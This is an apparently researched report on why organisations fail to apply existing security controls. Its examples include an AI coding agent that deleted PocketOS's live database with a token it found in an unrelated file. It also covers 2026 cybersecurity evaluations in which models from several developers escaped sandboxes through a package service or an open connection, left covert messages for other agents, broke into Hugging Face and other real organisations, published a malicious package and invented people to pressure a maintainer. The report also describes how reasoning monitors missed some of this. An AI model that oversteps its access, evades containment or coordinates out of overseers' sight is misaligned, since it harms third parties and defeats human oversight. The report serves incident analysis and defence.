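During these incidents, Amazon was pressing its engineers to use AI more. In November 2025, a few weeks before the Cost Explorer interruption, an internal memo made Kiro the company's recommended AI development tool, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). People Matters reports that the memo was signed by Peter DeSantis, a senior AWS executive, and Dave Treadwell, the retail technology executive who later led the response to the March outages.

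Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, according to unnamed sources cited in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* describes an internal document that set a similar goal for the retail division, where 80% of engineering teams were to adopt AI practices, up from about 60% in February 2026. Most teams were also expected to triple their software release speed, and at least 25 teams aimed for a tenfold gain in output. Amazon's most senior executives tracked progress. A spokesperson said the company does not centrally mandate particular AI tools.

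The pressure led to some pointless use of AI. A group of employees built a leaderboard called Kirorank that ranked colleagues by the number of tokens, or small units of text, their AI tools processed. Some employees gave agents unnecessary tasks to raise their scores, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. One told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they were not using AI enough. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026, and Treadwell reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

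Reports differ on whether AI use affected Amazon employees' careers. Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*, published in February, reported that Amazon considered AI use in personnel evaluations. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amazon told employees their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several believed that managers watched the counts anyway. Employees who believed this had a reason to use AI more, whatever the official policy was.

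This is good evidence of pressure to use AI, but it does not show why AWS let an agent act without a second person's approval. Nobody has reported that the engineers in December were trying to meet a target. They could have met a weekly-use target by asking Kiro to explain a few lines of code, without giving it access to a live system.

The target for release speed conflicts more directly with two-person approval. If a team makes ten changes a week and each takes a colleague an hour to review, tripling the number of changes raises review time from 10 hours to 30. The team then has to find the extra time, review less carefully or exempt some changes. However, the document with this target dates from 2026 and concerned the retail division rather than AWS, so it may not describe the pressure on engineers in December.

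The metrics People Matters lists cover how often staff used the tools, what they produced with them and how satisfied they were. None measures how many changes had a second reviewer or how many agents had more access than they needed. Economists would expect effort to go to the tasks a company measures and rewards. Amazon's managers knew of this risk in general terms, since the internal document cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

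### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS had no adoption targets on Amazon's scale, and its case is better documented. The deletion happened on 24 April 2026, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account within two days, and the hosting company, Railway, published its own a few days later.

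Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it came across a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit in which Railway stores a customer's data. It found the API token it needed in a file unrelated to the task, then sent Railway a single command that deleted the volume holding PocketOS's live database in nine seconds.

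Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in the test and live environments. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the shared name, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a model can produce a plausible story about its own behaviour afterwards.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor advertised protections against destructive commands. Crane says both failed. The rule the agent quoted in its reply forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, so read literally it did not cover a command to a hosting company. A broader rule might have helped, but an instruction only makes an action less likely, while withholding the necessary permission prevents it.

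PocketOS had separate test and live environments, but the token worked in both. A review of the agent's permissions would have had to cover more than Crane had deliberately granted, because an agent that can read a computer's files can use any working credential stored in them. The developers described by Salomon and colleagues had a similar problem, since their agents ran on computers that held credentials for live databases.

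### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for PocketOS's services. He says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it had he known. He also claims that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave complete control.

Railway disputes the last point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says customers could already create tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment. Crane's token covered his whole account, the widest scope available. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway was partly to blame, because its process did not make the right choice obvious and the easiest option gave customers a token that could do more than they needed.

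Crane was therefore wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment, but he may have been right that they could not be limited by operation. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions none that could change domains but not delete data. Users could grant individual permissions only to connections for outside applications. A token limited to the staging environment should have protected the live database. But if Crane needed to manage the domains of live services, he would have needed a token for the live environment, which might still have been able to delete the volume.

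Railway had built part of what least privilege requires, but PocketOS had not used it. There was also no limit on which operations the token could perform. If Railway had never built such a limit for tokens of this kind, its absence was not strictly a failure to apply an existing control.

### A delay for people but not for programs

Railway's handling of deletions is a much clearer example of a company applying a control in one place and not in another. Railway waited 48 hours before destroying a volume that a customer had deleted through the dashboard, its website for managing projects, but destroyed the volume at once when a program sent the same instruction through the API.

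Railway had described the delay before the PocketOS deletion. In Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, a deletion made through the dashboard goes through these steps:

1. Railway checks that the user may access the environment and is an administrator.
2. The user completes two-factor login, if they have set it up.
3. Railway marks the volume for deletion and e-mails the project's administrators.
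4. For 48 hours, an administrator can cancel the deletion and restore the volume.
5. If nobody cancels, Railway permanently destroys the data.

The code in that post has a setting for whether a deletion is delayed or immediate. Railway therefore had the mechanism, and it extended the delay to the API within about a week of the PocketOS incident. This suggests that the technical work was modest.

Railway had a reason for treating the API differently. Abdelwahab writes that customers' automated scripts relied on commands taking effect when they sent them, and a company that changes such behaviour risks breaking its customers' software. The API's documentation also stated that the deletion was permanent. But a script that runs the wrong deletion does as much harm as a person who clicks the wrong button, and nobody may be watching when it runs. Abdelwahab also describes Railway's philosophy as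 one "where every action is undo-able", a standard the API did not meet even before any agent used it.

Railway's staff already knew that the API and the dashboard handled deletion differently. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer used the API to delete one of two conflicting volumes and chose the one with the company's live data. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer (antjanlaban, 2026) asked whether Railway could recover the volume from any of its own backups. An employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee did not offer to recover the data or suggest that the difference was a fault.

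The customer writes of having deleted the volume personally and does not mention an AI agent. The protection therefore depended on whether a command went through the dashboard or the API, not on whether a person or a program was responsible for it. Programs still had less protection because they mostly used the API, while people mostly used the dashboard. This difference matters more with AI agents because they can send API commands on their own initiative, while an ordinary script sends only those a programmer wrote into it.

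A 48-hour delay would almost certainly have saved PocketOS's data, because Crane noticed the failure almost immediately and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. His customers might still have lost service until somebody restored the volume, but only briefly.

### The backups and the loss

The deletion also seemed to have destroyed PocketOS's backups. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume itself, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS's latest usable copy elsewhere was three months old. Backups stored with the volume can be used to undo a bad change to the data, but not to recover a deleted volume.

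Crane restored the three-month-old copy. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived at car-rental firms to collect vehicles, but the firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had restored the data by 27 April, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure, and that the deletion through the API had made a customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than Crane's widely read post suggested. PocketOS and the rental firms still had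 several days of disruption, although the rental firms had chosen neither the agent nor the hosting company.

PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by keeping the token out of the agent's reach, Cursor by blocking the command, and Railway by delaying it. Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway's delay would have been the most dependable protection, because it did not require each customer to find every stored token or the model to follow its instructions.

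### What Railway changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API now had the same 48-hour delay as those through the dashboard. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups. It promised to make clearer how much access each token gives, but did not announce tokens limited to particular operations.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service that uses short-lived tokens, offers only a fixed set of tools, and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach. The fixed tools limit what an agent can do through that connection, but an agent that finds an old token in a file can still send commands straight to the API, as PocketOS's agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that with this service "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

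The delay has caused some confusion. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a later thread on Railway's forum, a customer reported that deletions were failing and kept repeating them because the volumes still appeared in the list. The deletions had worked, but Railway was keeping the data for 48 hours in case the customer wanted it back.

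## AI developers' test environments that reached outside systems, 2026

PocketOS's founder did not know how much the token in his files could do. In 2026, several AI developers found comparable gaps in their own test environments, even though studying agents' abilities is part of their work. During cybersecurity tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations that had no part in the tests. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, agents also targeted real people.

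The tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems, which helps developers decide what safeguards it needs before release. The model typically has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Testers switch off the filters that stop released models from doing such work, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The model runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

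With the filters off, more depends on the controls around the model. Staff can verify before a test that the sandbox is sealed, restrict outbound traffic to approved destinations, and monitor the test live so that they can stop it. A rule can also require staff to report anything unexpected to people with the authority to act. Sealing a sandbox may make a test less realistic, but monitoring it need not affect the result, so the wish for an accurate measurement does not explain missing supervision.

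### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated" in its first statement, on 21 July. Models could install software only through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. But that service could reach the internet to fetch packages, and from May, agents misused it to get online and to leave notes for agents in other runs.

In July, agents taking a test called ExploitGym did both again. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material about the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of its live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

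The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows how much its staff had noticed by then.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network led responders to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
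| 5 July | After heavy agent activity had crashed the package service, responders found signs of a takeover at administrator level | They rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential and blocked the known route; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of permissions linked to the package service | Staff investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs |

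OpenAI gives no reason for the advice on 27 June, but its reason for resuming tests on 7 July is clearer. Responders had found and repaired a software flaw, and the leaders handling the incident did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate. Agents were online again by 8 July.

Some staff had known about the message board for weeks. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". This is consistent with the June finding if the on-call responders never passed it on. According to WIRED, it remains unclear why they apparently did not, and a spokesperson asked about it repeated only that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

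Staff at Knight generally did not review the warning e-mails, whereas OpenAI's responders investigated their alert, traced it to the right test and then let the test run. OpenAI already had an incident response plan, but it later promised clearer rules on when to escalate and who may stop a run, which suggests that the plan had not settled those points for misbehaving models.

The alert that finally prompted the wider investigation came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, not from the intrusion at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore detected a threat to OpenAI, and staff discovered the harm to Hugging Face while investigating that threat.

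### Monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere

OpenAI had a more suitable control in chain-of-thought monitoring, which uses a program to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents this way, but not these evaluations. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring".

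OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has improved those monitors using knowledge of the incident, so the versions available in July might have done worse. But even a late alert would have helped, because the intrusion lasted for days.

Outbound filtering was in place but incomplete. It blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent then went through the package service. OpenAI had also given many test runs the same credential for that service. It removed the credential after the July outage, which suggests the tests could run without it.

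Some of the missing protections were even simpler. In OpenAI's later experiments, running the model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Those experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI had reasons to test without its full product safeguards. But OpenAI could have instructed the model to stay within the exercise and still measured whether the model could solve it.

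Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. It also reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes a lawyer, Ilia Kolochenko, who expects the company running such a test to be fully liable. But the article says Hugging Face is unlikely to sue, since it and OpenAI have been praising each other's handling of the incident. Attorneys general from 15 US states have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence.

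OpenAI's own work also suffered. The company paused part of its training, moved staff to security work and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a severe alert, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

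OpenAI also removed the package service from the affected research environment and is adding separate layers of network filtering. The company's own account is the only public one of how staff handled the warnings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but the study's scope excluded the company's investigation process and planned fixes.

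### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs. Across the three incidents, models had entered the systems of three organisations, mostly by basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

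The models were working in an environment built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected after what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company had noticed, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic had reached before it published its findings.

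The first search missed a fourth incident, an intrusion in January 2026. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic explained on 9 September that the first search had relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of runs with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incident of similar severity.

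The most direct protection would have been to test the connection before the exercise began, to confirm that the environment was isolated. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

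Anthropic had more layers of control elsewhere. A company-wide security effort that began in April set Anthropic's own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. "What this work missed was evaluations", the company wrote, above all those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

This is a less clear example of failing to apply an existing control than OpenAI's unused monitor, because Anthropic could not simply switch on its own filter in Irregular's systems. Like Drift's customers, Anthropic depended on a supplier's security. But it supplied the models and could set conditions for testing them, as it did within weeks. Its statement that its "internal security posture" did not contribute to the incidents is therefore true only in a narrow sense. The intruding models did not have to break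 out of Anthropic's network, but Anthropic itself decided to accept a partner's environment without checking it. The company says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

The owners of the outside systems bore the immediate harm. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In another case, 15 real systems installed a malicious software package that a model had published, and the model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

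### How Anthropic judged the models

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Its main evidence was the models' written reasoning, which often described the targets as part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what it wrote.

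Anthropic now describes two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would require it to stop, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. It reached this view partly by changing the evidence at points in the original records and rerunning the models from there.

- Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, mostly continued when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
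- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic had found this encouraging in July, but in most reruns the model carried on, so the original outcome may have been luck.

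Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done, coordinated with other agents or pursued goals beyond the exercise. It has not yet studied the January incident as closely.

Before resuming the tests, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners testing models without the usual safeguards must now verify isolation before every evaluation, monitor runs continuously and check that each task can be solved. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, whereas a false description gives the model a reason to think the real internet is part of the exercise.

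### AISI's deliberate choice and its missing supervision

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff deliberately gave agents internet access so the agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. Staff ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

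In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, although it admits that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

AISI allowed internet access for a reason, and doing so had been common practice in such tests. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls, including outbound filtering, in all its other evaluations. Filtering here could have let agents download approved tools while blocking much of their other activity, though it would have made the tests somewhat less realistic.

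AISI had nothing designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. The case for allowing internet access does not excuse this, and if anything, the open connection made live monitoring more necessary. The agents' misconduct began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic.

Escalation then worked well. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. At OpenAI, 22 days passed between the alert that responders linked to ExploitGym and the one that led to its shutdown. AISI had a plainer warning, however, because its staff quickly found the malicious code on a public website.

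The misconduct in AISI's test also began four days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. That announcement concerned an escape from a supposedly sealed environment, so it did not directly call into question a test with authorised internet access. But it showed how far current models might go to finish a difficult exercise, and AISI's older risk judgement rested on an assumption about that.

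AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is adding network controls and live monitoring to its cybersecurity exercises and checking that models can solve each task in the intended way. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear to have no permitted solution.

### Confirmations from Meta and Google

Meta said on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet and breached an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). The same article describes a test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers. In September, The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Google had confirmed the breaches.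 These brief accounts show that the problem affected models from several developers, but they do not establish which controls the companies used elsewhere.

### Whether the old controls would have been enough

These incidents can be read as evidence that ordinary controls no longer suffice, more than as neglect of those controls. An internal package service is a normal arrangement, and it works for software that only requests packages. A conventional program that cannot find a file reports an error, but these agents looked for another way to get it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, attribute failures such as deception and cheating on a task to the models, and failures such as weak isolation and inadequate monitoring to the systems around them. They argue for protection at both levels.

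The OpenAI case supports this reading best. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They found flaws in the package service that its developer did not know about, so a routine check against known weaknesses would have missed them. OpenAI's engineers made a sensible, conventional repair on 5 and 6 July, and agents defeated it about a day after testing resumed.

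No unknown flaw prevented staff from reporting what they saw in May or stopping the run in June. The agents' ingenuity also does not explain why OpenAI did not apply its reasoning monitors to these tests. It is less clear whether stricter filtering alone would have contained the agents. OpenAI concludes that least privilege and isolation "remain as vital as ever" but that nobody should rely on any single control. It had tested its sandbox, so the failure there was partly in the design, and more complete coverage might not have prevented it.

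Anthropic's incidents give the competing interpretation much less support. The models needed no new technique to leave the environment, because the connection was open. At AISI, conventional monitoring detected the activity and a human reviewer rejected the malicious code. In both cases, the models' conduct determined how much damage the gap could do, but network engineers would have recognised this kind of gap.

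Newer controls have their own weaknesses. Anthropic tested its monitors on the records of its incidents. Those that review a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox, reliably caught the behaviour. Such statements have no effect on a filter that refuses a connection, which is a reason to keep the older control even where a more sophisticated one is available.

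## What economics explains

Extending an existing control to more accounts costs money, even for an organisation that already has the procedure, the tool and the staff. A hypothetical company with 2,000 employees and 90,000 machine accounts has 45 machine accounts per employee, which is between the 17 that Veza counted and the 109 that Palo Alto Networks reported. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each account and is paid $60 an hour, reviewing the employees' accounts takes 100 hours and costs $6,000, while reviewing the machine accounts takes 4,500 hours and costs $270,000.

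Three minutes is optimistic for an account like "svc-report-02". If one machine account in ten has no known owner, and finding each owner takes half an hour, the search adds 4,500 hours. Other controls also cost money to run. Ekelund and Iskoujina (2019), in *Cybersecurity Economics*, describe an international financial company that spent about £1.1 million a year on an application firewall, two-factor login and fraud detection for a single asset.

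The company could instead review only the 2,000 machine accounts with the most access, which would again take 100 hours. Whether it should review more accounts depends on how much loss the extra reviews would prevent.

### How much a firm should spend

The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It starts with *v*, the probability that an attack succeeds against the firm's present defences, and *L*, the loss if it does. (Strictly, *L* is the loss multiplied by the chance that anybody attacks. The examples below treat an attack as certain.) The firm spends an additional amount *z*, which lowers the probability of a breach from *v* to *S(z, v)*. Its net benefit is the reduction in expected loss minus the spending:

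[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. A firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

One simple formula with this property is *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. If *a* is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach, and it takes $300,000 to cut it to a quarter. At any level of spending, the next dollar saves *avL*/(*az* + 1)² of expected loss. Setting this equal to one dollar gives the best amount to spend:

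*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

The table applies the formula to a firm with a 10% chance of a breach that would cost it $4 million and cost others $12 million.

| Whose view | *v* | *L* | *avL* | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, counting its own loss | 0.10 | $4 million | 4 | $100,000 |
| Society, counting everyone's loss | 0.10 | $16 million | 16 | $300,000 |
| Managers who underestimate the risk | 0.02 | $4 million | 0.8 | $0 |

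The firm spends $100,000 to cut its expected loss from $400,000 to $200,000, which leaves it $100,000 ahead. Spending another $200,000 would halve the remaining risk, from 5% to 2.5%. That would save the firm and the outsiders a combined $400,000, but only $100,000 of the saving would go to the firm, so it doesn't spend the extra money.

Managers who put the chance of a breach at 2% spend nothing, because they expect even the first dollar to save only 80 cents. This underestimate leaves the firm with an expected loss of $400,000, when better-informed spending could have kept expected losses and spending to a combined $300,000. Managers would also spend nothing at any estimate up to 2.5%, and only about $41,000 at 5%. A firm that has never traced an incident to a machine account could easily make an estimate that low.

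Better estimates are hard to get, and Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find the probabilities. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a project for the US Department of Homeland Security, surveyed senior executives and found that every type of firm struggled to estimate future losses. Chief financial officers were less confident than security chiefs that their firms could anticipate breaches and estimate what they would cost. A security chief who asks for a budget may therefore have to convince a chief financial officer who doubts the estimates.

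### The 37% limit and the cost of getting started

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without the spending. In the example, the firm spends 25%, which is the highest share this formula can give.

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit for two families of formulas and left open whether it held for all others that met their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed exceptions where the best investment is up to 50% of the expected loss, and others where it approaches 100% once one technical condition is relaxed. Mathematicians later proved the limit for a much wider range of formulas, but Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, accept that it fails outside the assumptions of those proofs. The limit is useful as a warning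 against spending as much on protection as the expected loss, but not as a budget.

The limit also applies only when there are no new fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm already has security staff and basic defences, so a little more money buys a little more safety. That assumption fits reviews of employees' accounts well, because the personnel database already lists employees and their managers. To review its machine accounts, a firm must first build an equivalent list, which is a new fixed cost.

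Suppose the list costs $150,000 a year to build and maintain. The firm would gain only $100,000 from the spending that follows, so it is better off doing nothing. Society would gain $900,000, so the list would be worth building for society as a whole. Fixed costs can therefore explain why a firm covers its employees completely and its machines hardly at all, when a smooth curve would suggest partial coverage of both.

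In Gordon and Loeb's other family of formulas, protection becomes extremely expensive for the most vulnerable systems, so the firm should concentrate on moderately vulnerable ones. With the same value of *a* and a loss of $400,000, it should spend nothing if the probability of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. An old program with its password copied into hundreds of scripts might be above the upper threshold, in which case the firm may do better to retire it than to secure it.

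Gordon, Loeb and Zhou turn the model into a procedure that needs no calculus. A firm sorts its data by value and vulnerability, then adds money to each group in fixed steps for as long as a step saves more than it costs. In their invented example, data worth $100 million with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million of protection, while equally valuable data with an 80% chance gets less, because the first few million dollars remove most of the risk. A company could sort its machine accounts the same way, by what each can access. It would probably leave many of them unreviewed, which is not necessarily under-investment according to the model.

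### Losses that fall on others

The security engineer Ross Anderson argues in *Economics*, a chapter of his textbook, that many security failures are caused more by bad incentives than by technical errors. A system is more likely to fail when the group that protects it is not the group that a failure would harm.

Bank cards in the 1990s are a standard example. American banks had to refund customers who disputed a transaction, while British banks could often claim that the customer had been careless with the PIN. *Security Economics* (Moore, 2024) reports that Britain had more fraud per person because its banks had less reason to invest in preventing it. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of liability, since the two countries differ in many ways. But the technology was similar, and the difference in fraud was in the direction Anderson's argument predicts.

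Moore gives a more recent example in the credit bureau Equifax, whose 2017 breach exposed the records of 143 million people. The breach may have led to more fraud against other lenders, and the US government had to worry about officials with security clearances whose financial details strangers now held. Equifax did not bear the full cost of this harm. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls the likely result "rational underinvestment".

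Executives interviewed by Gordon and colleagues described their decisions in much the same way. They thought about risk mainly as their firm's expected loss and gave little or no weight to losses elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than the theory alone, although the interviews took place more than a decade ago.

Customers could correct the problem by paying more for a secure supplier, but they usually can't tell which suppliers are secure. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a model published by the Bank of Canada, firms under-invest because their clients cannot observe what they spend. Microsoft's customers could not see that a signing key was seven years old, and Salesloft passed Zscaler's questionnaire. Moore adds that cloud providers can't always see how carefully their customers behave either. Railway, for example, did not know what PocketOS kept in its files.

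An externality alone cannot explain why a company treats machines differently from employees. If hackers copy a customer's data, the customer loses the same amount whether the hackers used an accountant's login or a forgotten service account. A company that ignored its customers' losses would therefore neglect both kinds of account equally.

One difference is the labour required, as the 4,500 hours show, and another is outside pressure. The card-payment standard has a stricter rule for employees' accounts, and a company that skips reviews of those accounts risks failing its audit. The looser rule for machine accounts gives the company a much weaker reason to protect its customers.

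### When safety depends on other people's effort

Some security work benefits everyone who shares a system, which tempts each of them to leave it to the others. The strength of that temptation depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian distinguishes three cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

Under total effort, the sum of everyone's work determines how safe the system is. If three teams search the same logs for signs of misuse, an hour of searching is equally useful whoever does it. The team with the most to lose will search until another hour is no longer worth its time, and the other two can then stop.

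Under the weakest-link rule, safety depends on whoever does the least. Cloudflare replaced thousands of leaked credentials in 2023, but hackers got in using the few it had missed. Careful teams therefore gain little from extra care unless the careless ones improve too.

Under the best-shot rule, only the greatest effort by any one party counts. The State Department wrote the detection rule that exposed the theft of Microsoft's signing key, and Microsoft then cancelled the key, which protected every other victim too. Most of those victims were protected without having bought the logs that made the discovery possible, which weakens their reason to buy such logs next time.

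The weakest-link case also violates the Gordon-Loeb model's assumption that each additional dollar spent on security does less good than the one before. Suppose a company has 5,000 leaked credentials, each costs $20 to replace, and the thieves will try them all. Replacing 4,996 costs $99,920 and still leaves a way in, so the last $80 may do more good than everything before it. After a leak, partial coverage can be the worst choice available, because the company pays nearly the full price for little of the protection. In routine reviews, by contrast, removing any excessive permission does some good, because an intruder or a confused AI agent typically comes across only some of a company's accounts.

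*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies cases where one party's carelessness can harm another that has taken precautions. In one example, two airlines must each decide whether to screen their own passengers' bags for bombs. Screening costs 95. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bag it accepted itself. An airline also has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bag transferred from the other airline, if that other airline doesn't screen. The table gives the expected cost to airline A.

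| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | 95 | 295 |
| A does not screen | 100 | 280 |

If B screens, A saves 5 by screening too. If B does not, screening leaves A worse off by 15, because A pays the full price and remains exposed to B's bags. Each airline therefore does whatever it expects the other to do. They can get stuck with neither screening, at a cost of 280 each, although each would pay only 95 if both screened. A charge of slightly more than 15 on any airline that didn't screen would be enough to make both screen.

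Kunreuther and Heal find a stronger effect on computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same numbers and ten airlines, screening is still worth about 82 to an airline if the other nine don't screen. With ten computers, protecting one is worth only about 13 if the other nine are unprotected, and this benefit approaches zero as the network grows.

The same reasoning can apply inside a company. Even if a team carefully reviews its own service accounts, attackers may still steal its email through another team's old test application, as happened at Microsoft. A team gains less from reviewing its accounts when more of the other teams neglect theirs.

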